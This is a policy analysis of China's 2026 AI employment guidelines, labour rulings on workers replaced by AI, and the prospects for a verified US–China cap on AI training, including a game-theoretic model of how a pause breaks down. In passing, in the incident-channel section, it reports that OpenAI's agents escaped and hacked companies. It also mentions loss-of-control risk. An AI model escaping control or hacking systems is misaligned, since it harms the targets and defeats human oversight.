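China's government aims to spread AI through industry, farming and services under its "AI Plus" programme. The core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). By the end of that year, more than 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan used AI.

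Officials paid more attention to AI's effect on jobs during 2026. The annual government work report called for better measures to support employment as AI develops. Li Zhong, a vice minister of human resources, announced an initiative on AI and jobs on 10 October, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). On 23 October the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines with 18 tasks.

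In the Chinese text reproduced in Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026), the State Council directs officials to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to be cautious about how fast and how widely labour-intensive industries adopt it. If a project needs official review before entering a market and could eliminate many jobs, reviewers must assess that risk at the same time. The State Council also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers in advance and help them find other work, but it set no minimum length for the buffer and no penalty for companies that don't offer one.

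The same guidelines promote AI. State investment funds are to support AI companies, eastern provinces are to develop the core industry, and central and western provinces are to take on work such as making smart devices and labelling data. Data labellers prepare the examples that AI models learn from. Models can now do some of this labelling, so the poorer provinces may be building an industry that AI will soon shrink.

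Performance legitimacy helps to explain why the State Council wants both to develop AI quickly, for growth and national strength, and to control how employers use it, to limit unemployment. A compute cap would hold back the technology without removing the AI systems that already threaten jobs. The October guidelines would instead restrict how employers use AI while largely leaving its development alone, and they resemble the limits on AI at work that American unions have sought.

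Still, the guidelines show that the party accepts slowing the use of a technology for social reasons. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, goes further in Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), counting the state's power to regulate the pace of AI development among China's advantages. He argues that AI replaces people, whereas the internet mainly connected them, but that the risk is manageable if change is gradual enough for workers to learn new skills. He also thinks there is no need to exaggerate fears of replacement.

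Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) quotes several other economists. Wei Qijia, who works at a research centre under the government's planning agency, wants to regulate job replacement that brings no social benefit. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants policies in place before the effects arrive. Wang Song, who teaches at the Central Party School, discussed the "Engels' pause", a period of the Industrial Revolution when British output grew but wages hardly rose. Wang attributed this to how people organised production around the technology, not to the technology itself. All of them work for state or party institutions, and none proposed limiting the training of new models in these remarks.

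### Two workers whom AI replaced

Chinese courts and arbitrators have made it more expensive to replace workers with AI. *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (Hangzhou government, 2026) describes the case of Zhou, who joined an AI company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor. He earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month for matching users' questions with AI models and filtering out illegal or private material.

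When AI models took over Zhou's work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month. He refused, and the company dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan. Zhou asked an arbitration panel for more and won. The company sued in August 2025, lost, and lost again on appeal at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court.

China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. The court said this means events such as a merger or a relocation. It found that the company had not shown that Zhou's contract had become impossible to perform, and ruled that a job with a 40 per cent pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

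Beijing's labour bureau had published a similar decision on 26 December 2025, about a worker who collected map data. The arbitration panel found that the employer had adopted AI by choice, to stay competitive, and could not make the worker bear the cost. NPR's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports several such disputes in Chinese cities and predicts that companies will look for more ways to cut costs, because the sluggish economy has squeezed their profits.

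The Hangzhou court published Zhou's case in a set of model cases on 28 April, three days before International Workers' Day. Officials evidently wanted employers to notice it. But neither decision stops a company from using AI. Zhou turned down about twelve and a half months' pay, which a company that saved his whole salary would recover in just over a year. Higher compensation would take longer to recover, but a company that expects to use the software for many years would probably still replace him.

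The rulings also protect only people with a contract. If dismissing staff becomes more expensive, employers may hire fewer graduates, who already have the most trouble finding work.

### When Beijing accepts international rules

Fear of unemployment has led the party to make domestic rules, but this does not show whether it would accept international ones. Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, explain China's varying response to international rules by two features of an issue: centrality, or how much it matters to the party's survival, and heterogeneity, or how much domestic groups disagree about it. China resists most when an issue is central and domestic groups agree. When they disagree, foreign pressure can strengthen one side, although the losers may later obstruct the agreement.

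The examples include territorial sovereignty, trade, climate change and arms control. Taiwan is close to one extreme, because the party regards it as vital and no important group at home argues for giving it up. Trade divided the ministries, and Zhu Rongji used foreign demands to help overcome opponents of joining the World Trade Organization.

AI covers several issues, and the two features differ among them. The ratings in this table are judgements that others could reasonably dispute.

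| Possible international rule | Importance to the party's survival | Division at home | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI systems may say about politics | High | Low | Refuse |
| Stopping AI from helping to make biological weapons | Low | Low | Accept, if inspections are light |
| Protecting workers from AI | High | High | Prefer domestic rules |
| A cap on training | High | Moderate | Resist, unless leaders see AI itself as a threat to the party |

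The last row shows a weakness of the framework. An issue can be central either because a rule would threaten the party or because the lack of a rule would. Climate policy moved from the first case to the second. China resisted binding limits on its emissions at the Copenhagen conference in 2009, then joined the Paris Agreement after smog had angered city residents and given the government its own reason to burn less coal.

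Chinese leaders could come to regard frontier AI as they came to regard smog. But people in Beijing could see the smog, while a loss of control over AI is still mostly a forecast. A serious accident inside China might make that risk more visible. Rising unemployment would be more visible too, but it would probably lead to more rules on how companies use AI, as it did in October.

It is also hard to know how central an issue is before the government responds to it. If observers call an issue central because Beijing refuses to compromise on it, they cannot then use its centrality to explain the refusal. The framework is more useful for identifying which domestic groups might support or obstruct a rule.

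### The officials who would have to agree

Xi Jinping could impose a cap, but he would depend on others to inform him about AI and to enforce it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes what each body does. The last column is an inference from those roles.

| Body | Role in AI | What a training cap would mean for it |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy, including data centres and chips | Some of its investments would lose value |
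| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Slower growth in an industry it promotes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Online content, data and registration of AI services | More companies to supervise and little to lose |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cybercrime, network security and intelligence | Less danger from uncontrolled AI, but foreign inspectors to watch |
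| People's Liberation Army | Military uses | Possible loss of future weapons, and limits on American ones |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International talks | A diplomatic success, if the others comply |

The Foreign Ministry would probably be the most willing of these bodies, but it is among the weakest. Asia Society finds that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the others and depends on outside experts. The army has its own network for following commercial AI. In 2018 the commission that oversees the army's technology set up groups to look for useful civilian inventions, and these have been visibly active in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an. Generals can therefore report to Xi about AI without going through civilian ministries.

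Before China joined the World Trade Organization, Zhu weakened the ministries by abolishing some of them. Xi has instead spread responsibility for AI among several senior leaders since the 2022 party congress. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, helps oversee national security and the internet regulator. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and technology. Xi could hear from Cai that AI threatens the party and from Ding that a cap threatens growth. He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads trade talks with the United States, also has allies in the planning commission, so he may be able to reconcile foreign demands with the planners' objections.

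China also has what Asia Society calls an expertise-authority gap. The people who know how to test advanced models have little power over companies or ministries, and the bodies with that power lack this expertise. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier AI risks in July 2025, but the laboratory cannot order a company to stop training. The network of Chinese institutions that deals with foreign safety researchers does not test models. The United States has a similar gap, so an agreement would require both governments to build new institutions.

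China could, however, build on the system of compulsory registration and testing that its regulators have developed over four years, as described in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026). The system began with controls on political information and now covers AI companions and, increasingly, agents. Official technical guidance from September 2025 also lists biological misuse and loss of control as dangers. Chinese companies must satisfy the internet regulator before they release a chatbot to the public, whereas American companies can decline the federal government's tests.

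Sheehan says these rules did not dramatically slow innovation. This is encouraging for people who want safety rules, but it also means the party has not yet shown that it would give up much AI progress for control. A training cap could prevent a company from building a model at all, while a rule against politically sensitive answers only restricts the model's output.

### Enforcing a cap inside China

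ControlAI, a London campaign group, proposed a stricter agreement in *A Narrow Path*. Its first stage is a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. National regulators, independent of politicians, would license training according to the computing power used. They could stop training runs, withdraw licences and, in extreme cases, break up companies.

The independence requirement does not fit a one-party state. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. The episode shows that the party can quickly restrain a rich company, but also that regulators respond to political orders. If the leaders wanted a particular training run to continue, an AI regulator could hardly refuse.

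China's nuclear power industry is a more realistic model. Its regulators are part of the government but have technical expertise, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some Chinese facilities. Foreign inspectors could similarly check compliance with a compute cap without an independent Chinese regulator, if the party let them into data centres.

Local officials could be a bigger obstacle to an AI agreement than regulators. Their careers depend largely on growth and investment, so they have reason to protect successful companies. Anhui province has backed iFlytek, known for speech recognition, and Guizhou has built large cloud computing centres. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. Compliance improved after Beijing sent its own inspectors.

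A data centre is easier to detect than a factory's night-time emissions because it needs a large electricity supply. What happens inside it is harder to see, and local officials might warn a company before an inspection or accept false paperwork. The October guidelines encourage more provinces to build AI industries, which also increases the number of officials with a local industry to protect.

Companies could avoid the rules without official help. One might train several models, each just under the legal limit, and then combine them, or use chips bought on the grey market. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make the first method harder by requiring approval for training runs well below the cap. Chinese technology companies reportedly resisted when the National Data Administration, which the government created in 2023 to open up companies' stores of data, tried to record what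 data they had. They would probably also resist a count of their AI chips, which is more sensitive information.

Party committees inside companies could help Beijing enforce an agreement if it wanted to, since they give the party a direct source of information that American regulators lack. But if China's leaders decided to cheat, the same committees could help hide a training run.

### Why a limit can look like containment

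Sheehan notes that US export controls on advanced chips have left Chinese developers with far less computing power than American ones. Chinese leaders could therefore see an American proposal to limit AI as a second attempt to hold their country back. Whether they would be right depends on what the proposal would limit.

Suppose next year's largest American training run would use 10 units of computing power and the largest Chinese run 3. These numbers are invented.

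| Rule | Largest American run | Largest Chinese run |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 3 |
| Each country stays at its own level | 10 | 3 |
| Shared cap of 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Shared cap of 2 | 2 | 2 |

A rule that held each country at its current level would make the American advantage permanent. A shared cap of 2 units would remove that advantage, because the United States would drop from 10 units to 2 and China from 3 to 2. A Chinese leader who expected the chip shortage to last could therefore gain from a strict cap that applied equally to both countries.

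That leader might still refuse for two reasons. American companies would keep their best existing models and their larger stock of chips, so they could run many more copies of those models. And if Chinese factories learned to mass-produce advanced chips, China's 3 might become 10 without an agreement, and the cap would then restrict both countries equally. China might sign while it was short of chips and leave once it had enough. An American president might also leave, as George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

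Loosening the chip controls would be the obvious incentive to offer China's planners and companies. Sheehan argues against making such a bargain in AI safety talks, because safety work that a government does reluctantly, as a concession, will not succeed. This argument is convincing for testing models for dangers, where officials can follow a procedure without trying to find anything. It applies less to a compute cap, since inspectors can count chips whatever the government's motives. But having more of the advanced chips would make it easier for China to abandon the cap later, so the United States would want to release them slowly or keep them in monitored data centres.

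Distrust also affects technical cooperation. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot assess the safety of American models without access to them, which people in Washington may see as an attempt to obtain the technology. The US government's close work with its leading AI companies strengthens the belief in Beijing that those companies serve American national security. In March 2025 the US government put export restrictions on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the few Chinese organizations developing real expertise in testing models.

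Chinese public opinion gives leaders little reason to risk an international agreement on AI. In a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, Chinese respondents supported regulation but preferred national rules to international ones. A leader who regulated AI at home would satisfy both preferences, and rivals could not accuse him of weakness towards the United States.

These domestic pressures therefore favour rules on how companies use AI more than limits on its development. The main exception is the fear of losing control, because a party that insists on supervising newspapers and chatrooms has a strong reason to prevent AI systems that nobody can supervise. The party could restrict Chinese systems without an agreement, but it could not stop an American system from causing damage in China, and this is its best reason to want American companies bound too.

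### What outsiders cannot know

Nobody outside the leadership knows how much weight Xi or his colleagues give to this fear. Outsiders know about the 1999 dispute over Zhu's trade offer mainly from unofficial accounts, and there are fewer such accounts about AI. Officials' positions show who is supposed to advise Xi, but he may listen more to someone else.

Outsiders can see the policies China publishes but little of the debate behind them. The State Council's guidelines combine caution about jobs with support for the AI industry, but outsiders cannot tell which ministry asked for which passage, or whether anyone proposed stronger limits and was overruled. State media and researchers at state institutions also have to stay within what the party permits. Their silence about a training cap could mean that no senior official wants one. It could equally mean that the leaders want to keep the idea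 for negotiations and have not allowed public discussion of it.

Actions that go against the party's other interests would be better evidence than statements that it takes AI safety seriously. If Beijing delayed a leading Chinese model because researchers feared losing control of it, the government would be giving up growth and prestige for safety. Strict censorship of a chatbot would be much weaker evidence, because the party would want that even if it thought advanced AI was safe.

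## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold regular talks about it and to open a channel for AI incidents, and Trump said they had also agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Neither accepted a limit on what companies in his country may build.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Joe Biden's administration held the first official talks with China on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They ended without decisions or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). Later that year Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

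Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, soon after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such models from China while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed to them. That gave China its own reason to discuss cyberattacks and crisis communication.

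After the visit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep these models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's foreign ministry announced something vaguer, a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports, and beef.

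Xi came to Washington in September. At meetings the weekend before, Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), then set out an agreement on AI. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promised a further exchange by November. They also agreed to create the incident channel and to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. In these documents the term covers all AI, not only systems smarter than people.

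Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but the fact sheet does not define an incident, and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. A broad definition might have required a call to Beijing when OpenAI's agents escaped in July, while a narrow one would have left the matter between OpenAI and the companies its agents hacked.

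The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

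| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What was in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep models from nonstate actors | A government dialogue on AI | China's statement about the dialogue |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, an incident channel and a new name for AI | Xi's call for safeguards and human control | The White House fact sheet |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and humans in military decisions | AI "always under human control" | China's general call for human control, but not the military understanding |

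The American accounts mostly concern terrorists, criminals and accidents, which officials can discuss without restricting American companies. The Chinese accounts are about governance and human control in general. They sound more ambitious, but they don't specify any restriction on Chinese companies either. Xi gave up little by asking for safeguards while Trump was refusing them, so his calls are weak evidence that China would accept a cap on training.

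The military understanding would be a bigger change, because China had earlier declined to endorse even a nonbinding document on military AI (McBride and Thierer 2025, *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*). But with no agreed text, either government can later describe the understanding differently.

### Why nobody at home had to approve

Trump needed no vote in Congress because the dialogue and the channel are political commitments, which a president can make and abandon alone. No company had to change its plans, so no industry had reason to lobby against them, and nobody lost a job or a contract that the government might have had to replace. In Putnam's terms, the deal fell inside both countries' win-sets because it differed so little from having no deal.

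The White House also reassured Americans who feared that talks might lead to further commitments. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position makes the current arrangement easier to defend at home, but a later step towards binding limits would look like the drift he warned about.

Trump's other requests at the summits were closer to voters' concerns. In September he urged Xi to produce more refined petroleum, when high energy prices threatened to hurt Republicans in the midterms. China also planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years, and the two sides agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Farmers, coal miners and Boeing workers now stand to lose sales if relations with China collapse. But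 those sales don't depend on an AI agreement, so these groups have little reason to campaign for one.

Lee's account of the Chinese side suggests why Beijing could accept an incident channel more easily than a trade in chips. Trump's administration had approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Chinese AI companies wanted it, but Beijing held up purchases while officials, whom Lee divides into security hawks and development boosters, debated whether the chips would deepen dependence on the United States. An incident channel threatens neither camp, because the hawks might get warnings about American systems and the boosters can keep building.

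A verified pause would require much more of both countries. The requirements in this table come mostly from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI progress. The domestic approvals are inferred from how each government works.

| | Dialogue and incident channel | Verified pause |
|---|---|---|
| American approval | The president | Congress too, at least for inspection powers and money |
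| Chinese approval | The leadership | The leadership, with cooperation from ministries, the army and provinces |
| AI companies | No new duties | Stop developing stronger models, train only in audited data centres, and open their research to scrutiny |
| Inspectors | None | Count chips and audit data centres in both countries |
| If the other side cheats | One country lacks a warning | One country may lose its lead unless it restarts in time |

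### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Even if both countries approved a pause, they would have to keep approving it. Gan (2026) uses an economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to show why this becomes harder as computing power grows. In the model, a leading country and a follower agree to stop making their models more capable, but they keep acquiring chips. Both would gain if the pause held, but each could gain more by secretly breaking it.

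The follower in the model advances both through its own research and by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower slows as it approaches. If its own research stays at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ d

Here d is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is how much faster the follower advances by learning than by its own research when the leader stops. With u = 3.9 and d = 13.2 per cent, a follower six months behind takes about 12 months to catch up, so the leader has more time than its lead suggests.

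The time a cheating follower needs to close the gap shrinks during a pause, even if both countries obey. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating in the second year therefore has more chips than one that starts on the first day, but has the same gap to close.

Gan then gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both keep and 1 from a race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If inspectors catch it in time, the other side restarts development and the cheat gets 1, the same as in a race. Cheating therefore does not pay if the chance of being caught in time, p, satisfies

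3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 2.5

That requires p to be at least 32 per cent. As catch-up time falls, inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of finding the cheat in time, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, its gain from a pause compared with a race.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | Payoff after that cost |
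|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the pause is worth less than racing and the agreement fails, even though neither country has cheated and the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

That date is an illustration, not a forecast. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. If the leader needs two months to restart its own development, the limit falls to 10.9 months. A verified promise that both countries will do the same safety research makes the pause more valuable and raises the limit to 25.5 months.

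Gan also treats cheating as successful if the follower passes the leader's frozen models, even briefly. But in one of Gan's simulations, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after the pause ends. If only that level matters, the follower has less reason to cheat and the leader has more time than the table suggests. Gan considers the money needed for monitoring but not governments' worry about what inspectors might learn, which would make them less willing to accept the agreement.

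The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, but domestic politics could end a pause sooner. AI companies would bear much of the cost and would want to restart long before the country as a whole did. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring doubles in two years. Congress would have to approve that increase after two years in which nothing had gone wrong, and some members would argue that the danger had been exaggerated. House members would also have faced an election by then.

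The two governments could keep the catch-up time from shrinking by limiting the growth of computing power as well as capping training. Chipmakers, builders and electricians would then join the opposition. In the United States, the added limit might also win support from towns that have voted against data centres, which a cap on training alone would not do.

### What the governments should try next

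Some experts think the two governments should not aim for a binding agreement yet. In July Sheehan proposed "AI safety in parallel", under which each country makes its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. The governments would share warnings about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan calls a binding agreement a bonus. He thinks a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would be worth sharing, even with an adversary.

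Sheehan doesn't expect the two governments to trust each other's promises. But if Chinese officials say they test for a certain danger, detailed discussion will often reveal whether they have thought seriously about it. That could correct either government's assumption that the other is ignoring safety in order to win.

This approach avoids most of the difficulties of ratification, because each government can choose measures that its own legislators and companies will accept. Brookings also favoured a modest technical exchange rather than an arms control deal or a bargain over export controls. But such exchanges do little about the prisoner's dilemma. A company that learns a better testing method may still rush to release its next model if it expects a Chinese competitor to do the same. Sheehan accepts that the parallel approach might not be enough and would then need to change quickly.

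McBride and Thierer oppose any binding limits on AI. They argue that the United States would obey a treaty while its rivals used the time to catch up. They also think limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, because companies would refuse to give inspectors the access they need to models, data and private code. They wrote in January 2025, before Mythos gave the Chinese government its own reason to want rules, though that reason does not guarantee that China would comply.

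Gan's result weakens part of their argument, because inspections can discourage cheating without being certain to detect it. In the example, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough. But a country that did cheat would succeed 68 per cent of the time. That would be hard to defend in the Senate, where doubts about catching cheats also counted against the nuclear test ban. Senators might demand much stronger inspections than the model requires, which would give the companies and the Chinese army more to object to.

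Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The case for a long pause depends on how dangerous a race would be. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's assumption that full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. With two countries racing, the risk is 80 per cent. A 12-month mutual pause reduces it to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause reduces it to 7 per cent. These reductions assume that when the first country reaches the most advanced level, the danger from both countries' development ends. If the other country's development remains dangerous, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

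Plan A would also need domestic support for longer than most agreements that Presidents Trump and Xi have made. The United States would hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 before development resumed, and the Communist Party would normally hold congresses in 2032 and 2037. The plan's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Cheaper inspections and shared safety research could narrow that difference, but the governments would have to develop and test them before 2035.

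Others want the United States to offer China an incentive to agree. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations has suggested loosening chip controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. The delay over the H200 suggests that Chinese officials may disagree about whether they want the chips. More chips would also make an agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from breaking the agreement takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement could not begin.

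### Dates that could change what is possible

Congress may settle part of US policy on chip controls before the next round of talks. As of 3 December 2026, it was considering stricter controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. If Congress writes the controls into law, a president could no longer loosen them alone as part of a bargain, and Chinese leaders would have more reason to see American proposals as containment. But the controls could also give the United States more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months.

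On the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the leaders held hands and hugged but their disputes over chips remained unresolved.

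A trade truce between the two countries is due to expire in January 2027, though BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that both sides agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. Bessent has led both the preparations for the AI talks and much of the economic negotiation. A dispute over tariffs or rare earths, metals that China supplies for electronics and magnets, could therefore interrupt the AI talks, as the embassy bombing in Belgrade interrupted the WTO talks.

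The new Congress also meets in January. If its Democratic majorities passed limits on American companies and Trump signed them, an international agreement would add less to the burden on those companies. But, as with the local votes against data centres, China would get some American restraint without bargaining for it. Congress could avoid this by making the strictest parts of the law take effect only when China accepted equivalent limits, though those parts would not bind the companies until then.

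The Chinese Communist Party's next congress is due in 2027. Officials will be competing for positions, and those who favour a deal may not want to defend American inspectors while they do so. A leader strengthened by the congress could accept more afterwards. Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for US–China relations (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). A timetable for inspectors to exchange visits would commit both governments to more than another statement about human control would.

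A serious accident could happen at any time and change opinion faster than an election. Mythos changed how Chinese officials saw the risk before it had caused a disaster in China. If a Chinese or American system caused real damage, supporters of limits would have an example to show legislators and party leaders. But if each government blamed the other, opponents would use the same accident as a reason to build faster. A working incident channel could at least help the two governments find out what happened before they accused each other. For now, there is no published rule for when officials should use it.
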